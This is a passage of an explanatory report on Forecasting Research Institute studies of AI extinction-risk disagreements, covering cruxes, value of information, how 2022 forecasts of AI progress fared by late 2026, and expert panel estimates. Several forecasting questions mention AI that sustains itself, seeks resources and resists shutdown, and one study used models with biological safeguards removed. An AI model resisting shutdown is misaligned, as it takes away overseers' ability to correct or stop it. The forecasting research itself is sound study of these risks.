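This limit applies to how far skeptics can expect to move, and a surprise could still move them a long way. But it keeps their VOI small however open-minded they are. The highest possible VOI is 0.0034 for someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and 0.244 for someone who puts it at 25%, about 70 times as much. FRI therefore also reports VOI as a percentage of each person's maximum.

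### What each group wanted to know

These are the median percentages for some of the most informative cruxes with a 2030 deadline:

| Crux | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of AI risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
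| An evaluator finds that AI could sustain itself and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

(Alignment is the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.)

Each group's best crux was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw such a change as a sign of strong new evidence and weren't simply planning to copy their peers. But participants took this sign seriously only from people whose reasoning they trusted. Of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven said a change of mind among those researchers would make no difference to them. One skeptic, Gus, explained that these researchers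 thought very differently from him and hadn't convinced him so far, so his response would depend on why they changed their minds.

Cruxes about what peers will think are informative, but they don't identify the evidence that would change anyone's mind. The skeptics' best crux is especially circular because most of the skeptics were superforecasters from the XPT, so they were partly forecasting their own views in 2030.

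The other cruxes matched each side's arguments. The concerned group cared about progress on alignment. The skeptics doubted that AI could kill everyone or would seek power, so they wanted to know about lethal technology and actual cases of AI behaving dangerously.

Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. One was whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 to 2030. Some participants pointed out that growth had been that fast in the late 1990s, and others saw no clear link with extinction. Others of the six were whether AI would write published review articles and top-ten phone apps, and whether AI would divide American voters by party. For the typical skeptic, there was also no value in knowing whether AI would write long programs without bugs or solve famous mathematical problems.

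A question could score poorly more because of its wording than its subject. Both groups thought it mattered whether AIs with different goals would all seek resources and resist shutdown, but a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this behavior scored zero. One concerned participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another said the answer depended entirely on who was judging.

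The concerned group did care about longer-term growth. The question about 15% growth by 2070 was worth 8.9% of their maximum, more than any crux for 2030. But participants disagreed about what such growth would mean, so it would be hard to use it to settle the argument. Across both groups, ten would become more worried, eight less worried and four neither. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

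Each person's best crux was worth a median of 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among skeptics. No single question for 2030 did nearly as well for a whole group, because people chose different cruxes.

### How reliable these answers are

Each group had only eleven people, so some of the ranking is luck. FRI tested this by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven from the participants, with repeats allowed. The concerned group's top few cruxes stayed near the top. Among skeptics, the crux about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the samples, but most of the order below the top few was noise.

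The conditional forecasts could be unstable. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on the question about two escalating disasters, their median estimate of the risk if the disasters happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The disasters had looked like one of the most alarming possible events, but after the hour the median person saw them as mildly reassuring.

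There is also little evidence about how accurate people are at conditional forecasts, because nobody learns what would have happened in the world where the condition failed. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them about a year earlier, which is a hint that conditional forecasting is a separate skill.

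### The best shared crux

VOI applies to one person. To find out whether a crux would bring two people together, FRI used the value of discrimination (VOD). It first measures how far apart their forecasts a and b are:

D = (a − b) × log(odds of a ÷ odds of b)

The odds of p are p ÷ (1 − p). The disagreement formula adds what each person would gain in log score by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right. VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement they should expect after learning how the crux turned out. It is positive if they should expect to end up closer together and negative if further apart.

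One person might put the risk of catastrophe at 60% and be 99% sure that AGI is coming. Another might put the risk at 1% and give AGI a 1% chance, but would also put the risk at 60% if AGI arrived. Their disagreement is almost entirely about whether AGI will arrive, and learning the answer should remove about 40% of it. FRI was looking for cruxes of this kind.

There are 121 ways to pair a skeptic with a concerned participant. For 49 of these pairs, the best crux for 2030 was the evaluator's finding that AI could sustain itself and avoid shutdown. No other crux was best for more than seven. Even so, it would do little for the pair in the middle of the ranking, Blake and Yael:

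| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If an evaluator finds this by 2030 | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If no evaluator does | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. FRI combined these into 22.2% using the geometric mean of the odds. On the logarithmic measure, the crux should remove 5.35% of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues express this as a fall from 22.7 to 21.5 points. Weighting the gaps in the table directly gives 21.7 points, a slightly smaller fall.

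The expected narrowing comes from Yael and Blake's disagreement about how likely a dangerous finding is in the next few years. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the average gap stays at 22.7 points, because nobody can expect their own forecast to fall on average. If Yael has overestimated the chance and Blake's 15% is right, the average gap shrinks to about 20.9 points.

The two groups would still disagree whether or not an evaluator made the finding. If one did, the median skeptic's estimate of the risk would rise from about 0.1% to 1%, while the concerned group's median would be 25%. Most skeptics thought the finding would be a bad sign. Some concerned participants agreed, because it would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner, but others would be relieved that evaluators had caught the problem by 2030.

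Skeptics gave this finding a median chance of only 1%, so they expected to learn little from the question. When FRI recalculated the question's value of information for skeptics using the concerned group's probabilities, the median was about 120 times as high, and the crux rose from eighth to second on the skeptics' list. If the concerned group is right about how likely the finding is, the skeptics will probably learn much more from the next few years than they expect.

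The crux about whether alignment researchers would become less worried was instead expected to increase the median pair's disagreement by about 10%. In that pair, Riley put the risk at 30% and would lower that to 15% if the researchers became less worried, or raise it to about 34% if they didn't. Claire's forecast was close to zero and wouldn't change in either case. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't become less worried, so Riley would most likely move further from Claire.

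Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why they found no better crux. There may be good ones that nobody thought of, or seven years may be too short a time to learn much about 2100. The two groups may also have pictured different events when they read the same question. For a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine a system holding out against a powerful government, while a skeptic may imagine a glitch that only technically counts. They could give very different conditional forecasts even if they would react the same way to whatever actually happened.

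### A second search, using interviews

FRI also asked AI experts directly for cruxes. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, as part of a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. A conditional tree is a branching diagram of events in which each event changes the probability of what comes later.

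Interviewers first asked each person for a forecast of extinction from AI by 2100. They then asked for events that would change that forecast a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases assuming an earlier event in the tree had happened. FRI turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters and one with a similar record, gave the conditional forecasts needed to calculate each question's value of information (VOI).

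FRI compared 13 of its questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored as more informative than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions resolving in 2030, FRI's were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, FRI's were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

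The best question overall was whether, by 2050, AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. It averaged 6.3% of a forecaster's maximum value of information (VOI). The best question for 2030 was whether AI systems somewhere would deprive people of basic freedoms on a large scale, such as by freezing their assets or stopping them from voting. It scored 3.6%, and the best platform question scored 0.28%.

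The platforms' questions are a weak standard of comparison, because people on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them and aren't trying to find clues about extinction. Still, the comparison suggests that the platforms have too few questions on some useful subjects. Questions about harm caused by AI made up 20% of FRI's set but only 7% of the platforms'. Asking experts seems to be a good way to find better questions, although even the best questions would leave most of a forecaster's uncertainty unresolved.

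The interviews showed the same difference in interests as the adversarial collaboration. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts also cared about advanced capabilities and whether anyone had solved alignment. McCaslin and colleagues consider this weak evidence because the samples were small. The experts were also highly concerned about AI and the superforecasters relatively skeptical, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of already being worried.

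### Where the cruxes stand in late 2026

One of the five cruxes below has clearly come true, and the other four are still open. No crux with a 2030 deadline can fail before then. Each cell gives the concerned group's median first and the skeptics' second.

| Crux | Chance of happening | Risk of existential catastrophe if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous mathematical problem from a set list | 10%, 20% | 20%, 0.12% | 24%, 0.10% | Met |
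| AI forecasts better than a team of superforecasters | 33%, 19% | 26%, 0.20% | 21%, 0.10% | Open, but close |
| The US requires testing before AI is deployed | 80%, 10% | 21%, 0.10% | 21%, 0.10% | Open |
| At least three of five alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 0.10% | 32%, 0.10% | Open, but looks unlikely |
| The median superforecaster reaches 5% | 30%, 5% | 28%, 1% | 17%, 0.02% | Open until a 2030 survey |

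**Novel mathematics.** An AI system had to be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list of 1900, or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. "Responsible" meant that people had found the key pieces of the solution by prompting the AI. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem, with the help of an AI model. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the proof comes with millions of lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers makes the formal decision, but either result appears to be enough.

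Neither group had thought this likely, though the skeptics had given it twice the chance that the concerned group did. In the summer of 2026, shortly before it happened, top human and AI forecasters still gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year, according to Alexander.

Yet if the participants react to this achievement as they predicted in their conditional forecasts, the gap between the groups will hardly change, remaining at about 20 points. Their reactions may differ from their predictions, as the concerned group's did after policy news in 2023. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether the mathematics has affected them more than they expected.

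**Forecasting skill.** The crux requires an AI system to beat the median forecast of ten superforecasters on 100 questions in 2030. Half the questions must be about quantities with a long statistical record, such as the price of oil, and the other half must not. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the closest comparison so far. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead had been 20 points.

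That result still doesn't meet the crux, which compares one AI system with a team of people. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. In July, FRI announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its own benchmark (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). AI would have to outperform the human team to meet the crux, but more than three years remain for that to happen. Both groups said they would be somewhat more worried if it did.

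**Required testing.** This crux is whether, by 2030, a US government regulation will require tests of AI systems before deployment. No such federal rule was in force by early December 2026, and a state law wouldn't count. The groups' forecasts differed more on this crux than on any other, with medians of 80% and 10%. By 2030 one group will look much better at predicting American policy than the other. But the median person in each group said the answer wouldn't change their estimate of the risk at all.

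**Alignment researchers.** This question resolves yes if at least three of Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah say by 2030 that their probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 has halved. Christiano seems to be moving in the other direction. In September 2026, his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In November, his figure for the next year was about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Losing control of AI isn't the same as an existential catastrophe, but these numbers make a halving hard to imagine.

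*The Problem* (2025), which Soares wrote with Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would be expected to end in human extinction. Unless Christiano or Soares becomes much less worried, the crux can succeed only if Nanda, Ngo and Shah all halve their estimates. If it fails, the concerned group's median should be about 32% and the skeptics' still 0.1%. This is the crux most likely to widen the gap between the groups, and it is on course to do so.

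One crux is whether the median superforecaster from the XPT will put the risk at 5% or more when surveyed again in 2030. Earlier surveys, or surveys of other superforecasters, are only indirect evidence. Under the same limit on expected updates, someone at 0.38%, the XPT median, can't give more than a 7.6% chance that their own estimate will rise to 5% without contradicting themselves. The skeptics gave this crux a 5% chance, close to that ceiling, while the concerned group gave it 30%. The concerned group could exceed the ceiling without contradiction because it already thought the superforecasters were wrong.

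If the superforecasters reach 5%, the two groups' forecasts would be further apart in percentage points but closer as a ratio than if the superforecasters stay below 5%. The concerned group's median would be 28% and the skeptics' 1%, compared with 17% and 0.02% otherwise. The difference would be 27 points instead of 17, but the concerned group's forecast would be 28 times the skeptics' instead of more than 800 times.

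## How the near-term AI predictions turned out

In 2026, AI solved a famous mathematical problem, about four years before the crux's deadline. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration had thought this unlikely. In September 2025, FRI scored the 38 XPT tournament questions that had come due. Both the superforecasters and the domain experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

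### Four results that came early

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts with what happened on three benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. These are the probabilities that each group had given to the results AI achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
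|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects such as law and medicine | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, reading-comprehension questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

On average, the superforecasters had given these results a 9.7% chance and the experts 24.6%.

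The International Mathematical Olympiad was the biggest surprise. AI systems reached gold standard in 2025, but the median superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. Those systems all failed on the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

Superforecasters had made the same mistake before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year the experts had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. That is more worrying than a single miss, because superforecasters are supposed to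 be unusually good at learning from their errors.

### How much the experts' lead is worth

One way to compare the groups is to multiply each one's four probabilities:

Superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.003%

Experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.2%

The experts' result is about 65 times the superforecasters'. A reader who initially thought either group equally likely to understand AI progress better, and who took this ratio at face value, would now be 98.5% confident that the experts understood it better.

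That is far too confident, because the calculation treats the four results as independent. They all depended on how fast companies could improve large language models. A superforecaster who learned in 2022 that AI would soon do very well on MATH would surely have raised their 7.2% for MMLU, and the correct calculation would use that higher number. The experts' total also suggests that the method is flawed, since taken literally it means the better-informed group had given these results a one-in-500 chance.

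Suppose instead that the results were so closely linked that an Olympiad gold guaranteed the three high benchmark scores. The chance of all four is then the chance of the gold, which superforecasters put at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. The ratio falls from 65 to 3.7, and the reader who started evenly split should be 79% confident in the experts. The true ratio is probably much closer to 3.7 than to 65, because a model that gets better at mathematics problems usually improves on other tests too.

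Even a ratio of 3.7 calls for some caution, because it compares the typical answers of two groups and few experts may have answered each question. McCluskey counted only two AI experts on one of the short-run questions. FRI also scored other indicators of AI progress, and a ratio based on the most surprising results will tend to favor whichever group expected more progress.

### The other questions

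Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, overestimating progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

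The experts therefore expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both subjects, but were closer to the truth only on AI. The AI experts may have known something about AI that the superforecasters didn't. But people who work on a technology may also tend to expect fast progress in it, in which case the AI experts were closer only because AI happened to advance quickly.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of XPT participants.

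FRI also scored two rules that need no judgment, one predicting that nothing will change and the other extending the recent trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

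The no-change rule would have done very badly on the AI questions, since it would have predicted no improvement on any of the benchmarks. It still did well overall, so an average over 38 questions is a poor measure of how well someone forecasts AI. The two groups' similar overall scores are therefore weak evidence that they understood AI equally well.

### Forecasts made since 2025

Forecasters have kept underestimating AI since 2022. A poor forecast from that year might, on its own, be weak evidence about the same people's judgment now, because large language models have improved so much since then. In 2025 FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI scientists, economists, other specialists, superforecasters and members of the public.

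In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened, using many of LEAP's questions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that anything these leaders promised within six months would take six to eighteen months would have done well. Company leaders mostly make predictions in interviews and essays, often without probabilities, so their record is harder to score than a survey panel's.

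Todd, a LEAP panelist, also scored their own forecasts. One was that by the end of 2026 AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. Most panelists gave a lower figure. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July.

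Experts also badly underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers that Todd cites, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040. OpenAI announced an AI-assisted solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

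Coding forecasts went out of date even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast. One reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of fifteen, so the score is a rough measure.

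Todd blames two mistakes for the forecasts that were too slow. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd assumed it might return to the older, slower trend. Todd also misjudged how test scores grow. When a low score is doubling at a steady rate, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. Someone who has just seen a model gain two points may expect another two, and their forecast will then be far too low.

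Superforecasters have since changed their minds about how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a LEAP survey from April and May 2026. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the superforecasters' median forecast for the date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2028, while experts expected this in 2030.

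Even these forecasts may underestimate the pace of AI progress. Respondents to the same survey also predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, METR, the research organization that maintains this measure, published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

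Superforecasters did clearly better than experts on one LEAP question, which asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. AI had probably drawn level by July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions drawn from prediction platforms. AI has not yet beaten them overall, and the comparison relies on superforecasts from 2024, but 2028 looks like the best of the three answers.

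Superforecasters did not necessarily think this milestone would mean much. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes several who thought AI would win partly because many of the questions are about data-heavy subjects such as weather and share prices. One argued that so many AI systems were entered that one would eventually pass the mark by luck. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to stress these doubts, but they show that people can correctly expect AI to reach a milestone while expecting little to follow from it. Many skeptics of extinction risk likewise expect AI to reach milestones without expecting extinction to follow.

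### How worried forecasters did

If worried people understood AI better, their near-term forecasts should also have been better, and they often were. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who had forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited them mainly through X and its monthly newsletter. Three-quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

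Their median forecast for FrontierMath, made about a year ahead, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Most LEAP panelists, answering months later, expected AI to score less than that even at the end of 2026. The earlier forecasters were also very close on a test of machine-learning research. They overestimated the score on one coding test, forecasting 88% when the actual score was 81%, and underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 points.

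Their forecasts about the wider world were worse. They expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

Within this group, people who expected AI to outdo humans at everything by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests this is because two people can agree on how fast benchmark scores will rise but disagree on how much a high score means for work outside the test. So the group's success with benchmarks doesn't show that the members who were most worried, or who expected powerful AI soonest, were right about AI's future.

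Some worried forecasters also expected too much progress. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario, published in 2025, in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent within about three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, checked its numerical predictions and found that AI was advancing at roughly 65% of the predicted speed. They raised this estimate to about 75% after more data came in by July 2026. But even this scenario underestimated revenue. It had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion.

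### Test scores and effects in the world

Biology is the best field for comparing what AI can do on a test with what people can do with it, because FRI has asked superforecasters and experts about both.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. One question was when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most people in both groups predicted it would happen after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025.

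The median expert had put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. The generalists gave similar answers. Both groups had therefore failed to foresee the arrival of an ability that, by their own estimates, made such an epidemic about five times as likely.

In a later experiment, however, novices with access to AI were no more likely than those without it to complete all three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete the tasks. One group had ordinary internet access, and the other could also use several AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% in the AI group, a difference that was not statistically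 significant.

Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them:

| Novices completing all three tasks | With the internet only | With AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
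| Everyone's median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time all three groups overestimated AI. Superforecasters were the least wrong, followed by biosecurity experts. The samples were small, and the differences between superforecasters and experts were not statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, superforecasters had the lowest median forecasts more than three-quarters of the time.

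The virologists' biggest mistake may have been predicting that 30% of novices would succeed without AI. They may have forgotten how hard their work is for beginners. A model can also give good advice on rescuing a failed experiment to a beginner who lacks the manual skill to follow it. The result supports the familiar skeptical argument that real tasks contain obstacles that tests leave out, but it comes from only one experiment with older models. After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If AI in the laboratory improves as it has on benchmarks, those predictions could be too low by as much as the original ones were too high.

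The two surveys also show that people connect abilities only loosely to risk. The earlier participants had predicted that the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Parry and colleagues' participants first answered after o3 had done so, yet their median estimate was still 0.3%. The two groups were different people, and some of the later participants may have been counting on safeguards. Learning the results of the laboratory experiment lowered their median only to 0.2%.

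### Should the misses change anyone's view of extinction risk?

People worried about AI can make a strong case that these results should reduce trust in the superforecasters' extinction forecast. The main reason to listen to superforecasters about AI is that their probabilities have usually matched how often things happen. But on the first AI questions to come due, they gave low probabilities to four things that all happened. For example, they gave AI about a 1-in-40 chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. The same people gave the 0.38% forecast for extinction in the same months, possibly also assuming that AI would improve slowly. They placed most of the extinction risk after 2050, so faster progress would leave more years before 2100 in which AI could be dangerous.

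Skeptics can accept these results and still argue that the speed of AI progress is weak evidence about extinction risk. Both camps in the 2023 collaboration expected powerful AI this century, and learning whether AI had reached most of the capability milestones would do little to narrow their disagreement. FRI also found almost no correlation in the XPT between the accuracy of forecasters' short-run predictions and their beliefs about existential risk. According to Todd, most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

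How far a superforecaster should move depends on how they reached their original number. Suppose one of them gave fast progress a 10% chance, and thought the risk of extinction was 2% if progress was fast and 0.2% if it wasn't. Their overall forecast was

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.38%

A superforecaster who would put the extinction risk at 2% if AI improved quickly, and lower otherwise, should raise their estimate to 2% on learning that progress is fast. Another might have put the risk at 0.38% however fast AI improved, and has no reason to change that estimate.

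The survey after the tournament suggests that the typical superforecaster was somewhere between these two. When they assumed AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median forecast of extinction rose to 1%, but the AI experts' rose to 6%. The survey's looser wording may explain part of the superforecasters' increase. Correcting their mistake about speed should therefore raise their forecasts noticeably, but most of the disagreement would remain.

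This calculation relies on superforecasters' judgment of what would happen once AGI existed, which nobody has tested. Their errors about the technology may be a good reason to trust them less about its consequences. But the experts have no record on those consequences either, and knowing how models improve may not help much with predicting how governments, armies and companies will use them. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, notes that people with excellent records on AI's abilities have done much worse on politics and culture. Nardo's example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier set of predictions by Kokotajlo. Most of its technical forecasts held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, but most of its political forecasts did not.

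Some XPT questions due in 2030 cover US spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services. Because the two groups disagreed strongly about AI's effect on the economy, these questions should be more informative than further mathematics benchmarks.

Tournament participants also estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 9%. A reader who is evenly split between the groups on this question should become 90% confident in the experts if Bostrom does so, but only 52% confident in the superforecasters if he doesn't, because both groups expected that he wouldn't.

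## Whether the gap depends on who is asked

The experts in the 2022 tournament predicted AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did, but only 32 of them specialized in AI, and all had volunteered. Experts recruited in other ways have since given quite different estimates of extinction risk.

### Who the tournament's experts were

The tournament report lists 32 experts on AI, 15 on long-run risks to humanity in general, 12 on biological threats, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate change. FRI recruited them by contacting organizations working on existential risk, university departments and research labs, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest, and FRI offered places to those with the most expertise. But it could choose only from people who had heard about a tournament on existential risk and were willing to spend several months on it.

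In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. The 44% covers all 80 experts, so the share among the AI experts may differ. People who have spent that much time on the subject probably know the arguments well. But people who think the risk is negligible seldom make a career of studying it, so some of the experts were probably worried before they became experts.

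A commenter on FRI's announcement says 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. If the 80 experts and 89 superforecasters are those who stayed, about 163 experts and 110 superforecasters started. The commenter thought the dropout could matter because superforecasters were used to spending their evenings on tournaments, while for an expert it was an odd thing to do. The experts who stayed might be unusually open to unorthodox ideas and might also take arguments about extinction more seriously. FRI could test this by giving participants a personality questionnaire.

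Dropout is very unlikely to account for the whole gap, although it could in principle. If AI experts left at the same rate as the other experts, the 29 who answered the extinction question were part of an original group of about 59. If the missing 30 would all have given less than the superforecasters' 0.38%, the full group's median would also have been below 0.38%. But in the first stage, when fewer people had left, the AI experts' median was 6%, twice the final figure.

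There are also doubts about how the superforecasters were selected. One participant believed FRI had wrongly counted them as a superforecaster, and another had the impression that the selection wasn't very strict. These are only anecdotes, and they don't show whether stricter selection would have produced higher or lower forecasts.

The eightfold difference between the two medians is small compared with the spread of individual forecasts. Leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of forecasts from domain experts and superforecasters for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. Recruiting a somewhat different set of 32 AI experts could therefore have changed the difference a lot.

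### A broader panel of experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has about ten times as many experts. When it launched in 2025, it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. Forty-one of the computer scientists were professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions. LEAP also had 60 superforecasters. Most had earned the title in the original tournaments, and the others had earned it through accurate forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Members do much less work than XPT participants did. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

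The ninth survey, from May and June 2026, used the XPT's definition of a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the medians without assuming either scenario.

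| LEAP experts' forecast of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The XPT's AI experts had estimated a 12% risk by 2100. LEAP's experts estimated less than half that, and they stayed below 12% even when they assumed rapid progress.

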